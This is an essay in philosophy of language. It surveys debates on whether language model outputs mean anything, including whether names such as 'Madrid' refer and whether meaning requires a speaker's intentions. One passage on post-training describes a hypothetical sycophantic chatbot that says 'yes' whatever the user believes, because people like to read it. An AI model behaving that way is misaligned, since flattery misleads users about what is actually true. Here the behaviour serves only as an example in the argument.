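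Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, but they deny that its words are meaningless. We understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. The stamps we have seen don't settle what "postage stamp" means either, since a country could make its stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is whatever people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a form of payment, we knew right away that people could buy stamps with them.

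They take another example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration to each other but does not define any of them separately. A student can use it without knowing what force ultimately is.

On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn how concepts relate from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They add that we can't determine a model's meanings from its architecture or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

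Conceptual role explains the meaning of logical words very well. If a symbol yields TRUE for the pair TRUE and TRUE, and FALSE for every other pair of truth values, it means "and", whatever it looks like. It doesn't stand for anything further. The standard objections to conceptual role show why a name like "Madrid" seems different.

One objection is that the view makes meaning *holistic*. If the meaning of a word depends on its links to all other words, a change anywhere in the network changes every meaning. No two people have exactly the same network, so no two people would mean the same by "Madrid", and its meaning in a model would change with every round of training. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore are the best-known critics of holism on these grounds. On Frege's view, by contrast, all speakers of a language share the senses of its words.

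The usual reply is that similar roles are enough. Critics answer that we can't compare two networks unless we already know which concept in one corresponds to which in the other. This objection is now somewhat weaker for language models. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that aligned word vectors from different languages by their geometry, well enough to translate, without prior information about which words match. Another reply follows Frege, who said in a footnote that differences in the sense people attach to a name are tolerable so long as the referent stays the same. But that helps only if something other than conceptual role keeps the referent the same.

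Conceptual role also seems to leave out truth conditions. It specifies which other sentences go with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but not how the world has to be for that sentence to be true. "Minas Tirith is the capital of Gondor" also has a rich role, because *The Lord of the Rings* has so many readers. A defender may reply that the network also contains "Tolkien invented Gondor", which marks the difference. But it marks the difference only if "invented" means *invented*, and so far the theory includes only links between words.

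Piantadosi and Hill reply that the right relations allow a thinker to work out the referent, as the description of a stamp lets us recognize a glass one. They cite experiments in which models needed only a few examples connecting words to things outside language to match their other words correctly. This is good evidence that models learn much of the right structure, but it also suggests that some words must be connected to things outside language. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, reports a similar view from the linguist Witold Mańczak, who thought that we can define most words using other words but must take the meanings of some as given to avoid circularity.

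Block's version of the theory requires more than links between words, because a representation's role also includes its part in perception and in decisions about what to do. A model that only reads and writes text has little of either. Piantadosi and Hill treat perception and reference as further parts of a role, which a system can have to varying degrees. People's concept of water, for example, was meaningful before they knew about H₂O and became richer afterwards. Models that also process images have some of the missing links to the world, although Schüle notes that their access to it is still indirect.

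But Block's requirement can't apply to each word separately. The child who overhears "Madrid" and asks where it is has never seen the city, and her word is connected to it only through other people. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, describe this as the externalist approach, in which a community's coordinated use of a word, rather than individuals' mental states, determines what the word refers to.

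## Names: whether a model inherits the bearer from earlier speakers

A child can use "Madrid" to talk about the city because the people around her already do. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can take over a name in the same way, and some critics think that it cannot. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained on text receives only form, that is, strings of characters in a certain order.
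2. Form does not determine what a string refers to.
3. Therefore the names in a model's output do not refer.

Many people associate this argument with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the paper with the eavesdropping octopus, but Bender and Koller's conclusion is a little different. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and argue that a system cannot *learn* this relation from form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could *produce* meaningful language.

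The second premise is hard to deny, since people on two planets could write identical texts about different cities. But the conclusion follows only if a system has to use what it receives to work out what its words refer to. A photocopier doesn't do this, and the "Madrid" on its copies still refers to Madrid. Saul Kripke's work on names suggests that people often don't do it either.

### Kripke against descriptions

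Kripke attacked a theory, which he attributed to Frege and Russell, that speakers associate a name with a description and the name refers to whatever fits it. For "Aristotle", the description might be "the teacher of Alexander". John Searle allowed a cluster of descriptions, so that one speaker could know Aristotle as Alexander's teacher and another as the most famous philosopher from Stagira. On this theory, it would be hard for a model to use names to refer. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), asks how a system trained purely on form could distinguish the facts about Barack Obama that belong to the meaning of his name from the many that are just facts about him.

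Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) argues that speakers often know too little for descriptions to determine what their names refer to. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, and still refer to Feynman by name. Speakers can also have false beliefs about the person they name. Suppose Luke, the logic student who texts that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake. His only substantial description of Peano fits Gödel. If descriptions fixed reference, his message would be a true statement about Gödel, but it is a false statement about Peano.

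Luke also believes, correctly, that Peano is the person called "Peano". But this description identifies him only if we already know whom other speakers call "Peano". Koch notes that defenders of description theories have more sophisticated replies, and that the debate continues.

In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes the reference of a name, either by pointing to the bearer or by describing it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and a person at the far end of the chain can refer to the bearer without being able to identify it. Kripke called this a picture rather than a theory because he did not think he had given exact conditions for reference.

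Kripke stated one condition on how a name passes from speaker to speaker. A person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain instead of continuing the old one. Without the condition, his aardvark's name would refer to the emperor.

In *The links of causal chains*, Kamp (2022) describes the causal chain behind a name as running through a network of mental representations. Each person who picks up the name forms a representation of its bearer, labelled with the name. Kamp also observes that every utterance both conveys a message and serves as a sample of how the language works. The people who wrote a model's training texts mostly cared about conveying messages, but the engineers who collected those texts relied on them as samples of the language.

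People named Madrid centuries ago, so a model only has to count as a receiver of the name to refer to the city. The main obstacle is therefore Kripke's condition that a receiver must intend to use the name with the same reference as the speaker who passed it on. Replies to the sceptic differ over what, if anything, can take the place of that intention.

### The history of the strings

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model receives only strings, but stress that these strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" in the training text because of earlier uses that lead back to Peano. Luke doesn't know this history and would describe it wrongly if asked, yet his use of the name refers to Peano because of it. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", its lack of knowledge about Peano is no reason to deny that it refers to him.

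Mandelkern and Linzen recognize that a name's history may not be enough for reference, because the user of the name may also have to belong to a community of speakers. They also distinguish a thick requirement on speakers' intentions from a thin one. The thick requirement, that speakers intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, is wrong, as Luke's example shows. The thin one is that speakers intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the name for whatever its history in their community makes it refer to. Children meet this requirement but ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet it, but they warn against expecting more of a model than of a child.

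They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that reads his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to exchange messages fluently, most of us would agree that his "Peano" referred to Peano. His case is a good reply to anyone who thinks a speaker must have seen the world to refer to things in it. But Izzy is a human being with intentions, such as getting out of the chamber, so the example doesn't show that something without intentions could refer.

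In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Gary Ostertag objects to the appeal to history itself. He holds that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that a good answer must cite something that made the difference between P and Q. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. Untreated syphilis still explains why John has paresis and two acquaintances without syphilis do not.

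The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than to some liquid found only on a distant planet, which played no part in that history. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever H₂O was. Ostertag considers whether the habits of chemists could determine which of the two the word refers to, and replies that chemists themselves apply the word differently in different experiments.

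Names have the same problem. Everyone who has used "Madrid" in the city has also been in contact with the ground beneath it, so causal contact alone can't explain why the name refers to the city and not to the ground. Presumably it refers to the city because people wanted a name for a city. But this problem arises at the start of the chain of speakers, when the name is first given. People settled what "Madrid" stands for long before anyone built a language model, so a model doesn't have to settle it again, just as a child learning the name doesn't.

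Ostertag's other point, that the links in Kripke's chain are intentions, is more troublesome for models. It means that a causal path from the city to the output is not enough to form such a chain. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models had these intentions, or if names did not require deference to earlier speakers, but he doubts that either is true.

### Training in place of an intention

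Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He thinks Kripke's condition, that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference, would be too strict if it applied to every use, because people use familiar names automatically. Once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that she does not intend to use it differently. But when she first learns it, something has to connect her future uses with those of the people she learned it from.

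Koch thinks that an intention connects a person's use of a name to earlier speakers' use of it, and that training makes this connection for a model. Engineers build models to apply words as the training texts apply them. Kripke required that a speaker intend to use a name for the same bearer as the person they learned it from. He introduced this condition to exclude cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, and a model without intentions can't decide to rename anything. Koch adds that engineers could build a system that departs from human usage, but that current models don't.

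One difficulty is that names can change reference unintentionally. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland until Europeans mistakenly applied it to the island. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. Koch adapts this view to models by replacing the speaker's information with statistical data about the words that surround a name. The referent is then the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training texts associated with the name.

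Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models encode words as vectors based on statistics, and there is little evidence that people do. A person who wrote "That ball is red" may have been looking at the ball, and a person who wrote an apology may have been sorry, but a model produces the same words without looking at a ball or being sorry.

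Green also thinks that Koch's condition for familiar names is too weak for human speakers. If a woman who had just used the name "Obama" several times told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to Obama. Yet she meets the condition, because she did not intend to use the name differently.

Green prefers to start from J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Someone who doesn't understand Swahili can still say "Mbwa anabweka" with some awareness that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The words keep their meaning, so the speaker has said in Swahili that the dog barks, perhaps truly, without knowing that they said this. Green argues that models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that the words they produce therefore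 have their usual meanings. This argument would apply to "and" and "every" as well as to names.

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what models are for, not how they work. He says engineers design them to continue our use of names, whatever the mechanism, and notes that a blind person can refer to a ball she can't see. Against Green, he argues that if models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts. His example is a cough that sounds like "go", which isn't the word "go" because the person who coughed didn't intend to say a word.

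Koch also says that he could make up the name "Buguhajorishka" without knowing that someone is really called that. His grammar would be perfect, but he would not have referred to that person. This is a good objection to the idea that grammatical competence is enough for reference. Green could reply that Koch's invented name and the person's name are different words, but he would then have to explain what makes a string one word rather than another. The obvious explanation is a chain of earlier uses.

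Koch's point about the cough is less convincing, because it threatens his own position. If a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it can presumably also replace the intention to produce English words. If it can't replace the second intention, we need a reason to think it can replace the first. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by contrast, denies that deference can replace intentions.

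### Borrowing a name without an intention

Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). In the abstract of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes meaning that comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words from meaning that comes from the language itself. Human language has both kinds, but a model's output has only the second. On this view, people who call a model's meaning an illusion have noticed that the first kind is missing and wrongly concluded that the output has no meaning.

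Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a fuller account of how this could work. He borrows Emma Borg's idea that intentions may have been necessary to set up a linguistic convention but not each time someone follows it. For names, he turns to Evans's later work, which describes a *naming practice* as a body of information that a community associates with a name. *Producers* deal directly with the bearer and can add to this information, while *consumers* only inherit it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we all use it to refer to Aristotle.

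Grindrod argues that models are consumers. Training gives them much of the information that belongs to a naming practice, as their answers show. Even fairly early models could often tell that the three names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" stand for a person, a place and an organization. He can therefore agree with the sceptic that models do not help keep names connected to the world, and still hold that the words models produce refer. The division may not be completely sharp. Grindrod mentions that a consumer with enough influence can change a practice, as a historian might by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle, and that a model that receives new photographs of Madrid from its users has at least an indirect connection of its own to the city.

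Evans held that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several practices can share a name. Grindrod's version drops this requirement, so it needs another way to tell apart practices that share a name.

His other approach uses Ruth Millikan's notion of a *proper function*, which is what a thing is for, given the history that explains why it exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A defective heart that pumps nothing still has that function. Words have similar histories. Speakers keep saying "Madrid", and hearers keep responding to it, because the exchange has served both of them well, and each use copies earlier ones. A particular use gets its function from this history, whatever goes on in the speaker's mind.

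On Millikan's theory, the sentence that the ants traced in the sand is not meaningful because the function of the words had nothing to do with why the marks appeared. The function of words does help explain a model's output, because people's reasons for writing "Madrid" affected where the word occurs, and training makes the model sensitive to where it occurs. Grindrod thinks this would not be true of a very simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before it. But such a program also puts "Madrid" after "Real" because people wrote about the football club. Its copies of the name seem to derive from earlier uses in the right way too, even if the program is too crude to count as a meaningful user of the language.

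### What the designers want

Samuel Wheeler agrees that a model's sentences can be true or false, but he denies that a chain of communication connects its names with their bearers. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. Someone who counted how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer would not learn anything from either philosopher by doing so, and the count would not depend on what they meant.

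The comparison is doubtful because what people mean affects the statistics of "Madrid". If the Spanish government had moved to Seville in 1950, people would have written different things, and a model would have learned different probabilities. Wheeler also supports his argument with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. But according to its replies to him, ChatGPT is reproducing public documentation and cannot observe its own workings, so these descriptions add little.

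Wheeler appeals to the designers' intentions where others appeal to the chain of earlier speakers. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" has no intentions, but its makers intended it to display the temperature, and when it works it displays a truth. Similarly, Wheeler argues, a model has the proper function of producing true and relevant answers because its designers wanted it to. This helps with Stone and Stojnić's doubt that designers can be the source of meaning when none of them chose the word "Madrid". The thermostat's makers didn't choose "70.3" either, but their general intention that it display the temperature was enough.

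It is less clear that a purpose of this sort explains reference. An engineer could train a model to give wrong answers about geography, so that it outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". The model's function would be to produce falsehoods, but "Barcelona" and "Spain" would still have to refer to something for the sentence to be false.

Wheeler adds that a model treats names more or less as Searle did, as bundles of descriptions. This brings back Kripke's objection. If nearly everything in the training text about Peano were really true of Gödel, then on this view "Peano" in the output should refer to Gödel, and the model would be right about who proved incompleteness. We could avoid this result by saying that the designers wanted the model to use names as people do. But this is very close to the intention Kripke required, except that the designers have it rather than the model.

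### Paris, France, and Paris, Texas

Suppose a user writes, "I live in Lamar County, Texas. What should I see in Paris?" The model answers, "Paris has a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a red cowboy hat on top." Paris, Texas, does have such a replica. The string "Paris" belongs to at least two chains of use, one going back to the French capital and another to the founding of the town. If a person had given this answer, her intention would normally settle which chain she was continuing.

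Within the model, the vector at "Paris" takes in information from "Texas" and "Lamar County". Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on an older model, BERT, whose vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. They also suggest looking at the probabilities of related words. In this conversation, "Dallas" should be a more likely continuation than "Lyon". Both methods are good for finding out which Paris the answer is about. But someone who says that the vector *makes* the answer about the Texan town is explaining the reference by the model's internal state instead of the word's history.

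Koch's training mechanism doesn't select a chain, because it connects the model equally well with both. His adaptation of Evans gives the wrong result if we apply it to the bare string. If 99 in 100 training sentences with "Paris" are about the French capital, the capital is the dominant source of the model's data about the string. "Paris" in the answer would then refer to the capital, and the sentence about the cowboy hat would be false. We have to consider the source of the data that shaped this particular answer instead. Pepp's appeal to the language doesn't select a chain either, since English contains both names.

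Millikan's theory fits this case best. The name in the answer belongs to whichever lineage explains why the model produced it there. Without the training texts about the Texan town, the model would almost certainly not have mentioned a cowboy hat, so the name belongs to the Texan lineage. Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's alternative view that what comes after a word can help settle its reference. But a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so on this view "Paris" might refer to different places in two answers that differ only in what comes after it.

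The accounts disagree when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the same user asks how many people live in Paris, and the model answers, "Paris has about two million inhabitants." The number comes from texts about the French capital, so on Millikan's theory this may be a true sentence about the wrong city. Wheeler would look at what the designers wanted, but they wanted answers that are both true and relevant, and this one is true only if it is about the city in France and relevant only if it is about the town in Texas. A person who gave this answer might have misunderstood the question or been badly wrong about the town, and her intentions would determine which. If a model has no intentions, there may be no fact about which mistake it made.

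Green accepts this. His example is "Aristotle", which can name the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He thinks context often settles which man a model's output is about, but sometimes nothing does, as also happens when people don't notice that their words are ambiguous. The same difficulty hardly arises for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", even though there is also a Madrid in Iowa, because the user's question, the word "Spain" and the texts from which the model learned the sentence all point to the Spanish city.

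## Whether words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything

A person who says "Paris" usually has one Paris in mind, and a model may have none. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think that this lack affects every word a model produces, not just the ambiguous ones. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* runs as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
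2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs have no meaning.

If words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything, and language models have no intentions, then "Madrid is the capital of Spain" isn't true when a model outputs it, and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" isn't false.

### Bats, glasses and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In their example, an English speaker named Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen an animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat. They naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she nevertheless said something false. If so, the hearers' interpretation doesn't settle which kind of bat she was talking about, and her intention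 apparently does. They add that if Sita couldn't tell which kind it was, it would be odd for her to say the sentence unless she was only repeating somebody else.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita has poor eyesight, we will probably take Sita to be the one wearing them. Either woman could also be wearing the other's glasses, which makes four readings even if the pronouns refer to nobody else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which one is correct.

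Other words need a standard of comparison. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, well above average for his age. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-old boys and false if she is comparing him with people in general. What a word means can also depend on the dialect. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the trunk of a car.

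These examples show that something has to select a reading, but it need not be an intention. When Sita mistakes the cricket bat for an animal, her belief, her intention and her choice of word all favor the animal reading, so we can't tell which of them matters. The conversation can also help select a reading. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the standard for a model's use of "tall". Hattiangadi and Schoubye set such cases aside, but chatbots mostly answer prompts.

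### From choosing a meaning to having one

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" contains no pronoun and no word like "tall", and nobody is likely to take "capital" to mean money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need a more general argument to show that this sentence is also meaningless, and they take its starting point from the philosopher David Lewis.

For Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains, a language is a function from sentences to meanings. There are infinitely many such functions, including one that assigns to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" the meaning that snow is white. People speak English and not one of the others because they follow a convention, an arbitrary but useful way of coordinating, like driving on the right. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, turns Lewis's account into conditions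 for a sentence to mean something in a community. The first few, applied to our example, are roughly these:

- people who utter the sentence ordinarily believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain;
- people who hear it ordinarily come to believe this, if they didn't already;
- members of the community believe that both of these things are so;
- their expectation that this will continue gives them a reason to go on using the sentence in the same way.

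Lewis called this a convention of truthfulness and trust.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that because a string gets its meaning from convention, a speaker who uses it with its English meaning has to connect her use of it to the conventions of English. They think this requires a belief about what the string means in English and an intention to express that meaning. The intention isn't enough by itself, because a speaker can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians who have no way of knowing that she means this. But they hold that without the intention, nothing connects the string with one language rather than another.

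This step is weaker than the examples that lead up to it. Lewis's conditions make attitudes necessary for meaning, since there would be no English if nobody had ever believed or expected anything. But they describe what members of a community *ordinarily* do, and don't require every producer of an English sentence to have the attitudes that keep the convention going. Grindrod's account of names relied on the same distinction between setting up a convention and following it.

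The number of possible languages doesn't make an intention necessary either. In one possible language, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that snow is white, but nobody has ever spoken that language, so none of the training texts are in it. The history of the string is enough to exclude it. The history may not be enough to settle the meaning of "boot", because people have written both British and Canadian English, but that is an ordinary ambiguity. The general argument therefore does little to extend the problem from ambiguous words to the sentence about Madrid.

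Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their conclusion even to "and", which seemed the easiest word to explain by its role in reasoning. They point out that an electrical switch can have the same pattern of inputs and outputs as "and" without meaning anything. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the word joins things that can be true or false, and they have already argued that a model's sentences can't be true or false. Their argument about "and" is therefore only as strong as that earlier argument.

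### What a model would have to have

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require speakers to have only *implicit* attitudes. Requiring speakers to think about their intentions before speaking would make the second premise easy to defend, but it would also imply that children can't talk. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she intends the animal, even if she can't describe that intention.

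Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. Tokens reflect how often strings of characters occur, and they often don't match units of meaning. Engineers use the same kind of network for images, proteins and brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing inside it indicates which of these it is processing. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway, whereas in their view a model has only memories of which tokens tend to occur together. They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or a piece of equipment.

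That last claim is true only of the initial vector. Stone and Stojnić use the word "racket" to show how training separates the later ones. At first, the vectors for different occurrences of the word vary more or less at random. Training then pushes some in a direction that makes "tennis" and "serve" more probable nearby, and others towards "din" and "banging". A trained model thus has different internal states for the two meanings, and these states affect its output. This is quite close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention. They could still deny that a state linked to tennis words is *about* tennis equipment, but that is a different objection from the one about ambiguity.

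The objection about tokens isn't decisive either, because people also have to work out where the words are. Speech reaches our ears as a continuous stream, and Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I wanna rack it", which a pool player might say.

Stone and Stojnić have a different reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Post-training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, and it need not consistently favour texts that convey a given message. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A sycophantic system might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, including the "yes" in both cases just because people like to read it. Such a system does not seem to be trying to convey a message, let alone to do so in Grice's way, by getting the user to recognize its intention.

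### Ersatz meaning

People use chatbots to find things out, which would be strange if the answers meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers supply the meaning. If ants left a trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader would automatically take it to be about either an animal or a piece of sports equipment, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning assigned through this pretence *ersatz meaning*.

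Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She will take "bat" to stand for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. If she took it to stand for sports equipment, she would learn nothing, but on their view she wouldn't have misunderstood the answer, because it had no meaning. Pretending that the answer means something can give her knowledge, but not by testimony, because nobody has told her anything. They rely on such knowledge themselves, taking their figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy from ChatGPT.

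Ersatz meaning explains why outputs *seem* meaningful, but not why the pretence works so well. Someone who treated ant trails as English would learn something true only by luck, but people who treat a chatbot's answers as English often learn true things. Part of the explanation must be that the people who wrote about flying bats meant the animal. This suggests that the output may get its meaning from their texts, as a photocopy does.

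Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, but only because a photocopier preserves the text. They argue that a model isn't sensitive to meaning at all, since identical texts with different meanings, like those of the two planets with different Madrids, would have produced an identical model. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of those texts. A better reason to treat the two differently is that a model produces sentences that nobody wrote before. To explain how those sentences get their meaning, we need an account of what makes a string an English sentence.

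### Conventions and the mechanics of speech

Stone and Stojnić frame the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot output is meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, even for people.

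In one example, Dr. X points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should get it at six, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, who is now in Room 9, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Another day, he accidentally sends the nurse a text he meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse is still right that the message meant something.

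Dr. X did intend to say something in English, so these cases don't show that words can have meaning without any intention. Slips of the tongue, like the quiz contestant's "rats" for "cats", are better evidence, because she used a word she didn't intend to use.

Stone and Stojnić explain slips with a model of speech from psychology. The concept a speaker wants to express activates an entry in her mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog also activates "bark", "bone" and "cat". The most active entry is selected, and further processes determine its grammatical form and sounds. Errors can happen at each stage. If the wrong entry is selected, she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket", and if the sounds get mixed up later, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

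On their view, the winning entry determines which word the speaker has produced, and the entry's history determines which word it is an entry for. "Racket" in the sporting sense goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, whereas "racket" in the sense of noise began as an imitation of a sound. Once someone has produced a word, it has its ordinary meaning, whatever she intended. A trained model also selects among items it acquired from earlier uses, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that it too produces English words with their ordinary meanings. It doesn't have to take part in the conventions of English in Lewis's sense. We count a chess program's output as moves in chess because the program conforms to the rules, even if it doesn't intend to follow them.

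The slip may be less of a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye than it seems. They could say that the contestant's concept of a rat became active and led her to say "rats", and that this was her implicit intention. But then an implicit intention hardly differs from the winning entry, and a model with separate states for the two kinds of racket has something similar.

### How a pronoun gets its referent

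A pronoun's dictionary entry doesn't determine whom it stands for, so Stone and Stojnić propose that a conversation has a running record that ranks possible referents by prominence. Every word can change the ranking, and so can a pointing gesture or stress on a word. On their account, "she" refers to the highest-ranked female person at that moment.

The ranking depends partly on how sentences are related. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" makes sense because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach" instead, we look for an explanation and can't find one. Linguists call such connections between sentences *coherence relations*. Stone and Stojnić illustrate their effect on pronouns with "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." If Liz did this because of what Phil did, the relation is Result, and "him" refers to Phil,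 the subject of the first clause. If the sentence compares what Phil and Liz each did, the relation is Parallel, and "him" refers to Stanley, who is the object of the first clause just as "him" is the object of the second.

Stone and Stojnić argue that the rule for Parallel is a convention of English, which a speaker can't override by meaning something else. They cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If coherence relations were only clues to what the speaker intends, readers should easily settle on Thatcher, the only woman in the sentence. The sentence remains odd even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

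This is good evidence that intentions don't completely control what pronouns refer to. But "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" still has two readings. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two underlying structures, or *logical forms*, each of which fixes the referent of "him". We then need to know which structure a particular speaker or model has produced. For words, Stone and Stojnić can point to the winning entry and to research showing that models distinguish word senses. For coherence relations, they mainly point out that chatbots give coherent answers, which makes it plausible that a model's processing selects a structure but is less direct than their evidence for words.

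### Arguing from answers to intentions

Cappelen and Dever reject the third claim instead. They observe that Claude answers when we ask it for the capital of Spain. Answering is an action, they argue, and things that act have intentions, so Claude has intentions. By similar steps, they conclude that systems like Claude and ChatGPT also have beliefs, knowledge and plans, a view they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

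They treat answers as evidence of intentions, not as what having intentions consists in. Similarly, standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence against Jones. He may be innocent, but that possibility alone shouldn't change our minds. They imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude has answered his question about Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Adam will find it hard to explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, and he can't consistently use exams to find out what students know.

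They can therefore turn Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument around. Suppose we already believe that Smith murdered Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun. Unless there is good evidence that Smith had no gun, we should conclude that he had one. Likewise, if meaning requires intentions, and we are sure that Claude's answer is meaningful, we should conclude that Claude has intentions.

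The answer then depends on how sure we can be that a model has a mind. Cappelen and Dever think that people are right well over 99% of the time about whether something has a mind. But we built up this record almost entirely with people, animals and objects such as refrigerators, and until recently only people could hold a fluent conversation. Cappelen and Dever recognize that the record is weak evidence about machines if we detect minds by detecting people, but they doubt that we do, since we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. Still, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's pretence would produce the same impression of a mind, so having that impression doesn't favor either account. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

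Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend the more modest view that our habit of ascribing mental states to chatbots gives us some reason to think that chatbots have undemanding ones, such as beliefs and desires, unless we find evidence against them. They are more cautious about consciousness. If the implicit attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are equally undemanding, this view may be enough to cast doubt on their second premise.

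### A football result

Suppose a user pastes in two results and asks for a summary. On Saturday Real Madrid beat Barcelona, and on Wednesday Valencia beat Barcelona. Real Madrid and Valencia have not played each other. The model outputs: "Real Madrid beat Barcelona, and Valencia beat them." The sentence is true if "them" refers to Barcelona and false if it refers to Real Madrid.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that it refers to neither Barcelona nor Real Madrid, and that the output is neither true nor false. A user who takes the output to be about Barcelona will form a true belief, and one who takes it to be about Real Madrid will form a false one, but neither user has understood or misunderstood the model.

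For Stone and Stojnić, whether the output is true depends on the sentence's structure. The sentence most likely compares two wins, so the relation is Parallel, "them" refers to Barcelona, and the output is true. If it instead presented Valencia's win as a result of Real Madrid's, "them" would refer to Real Madrid, and the output would be false.

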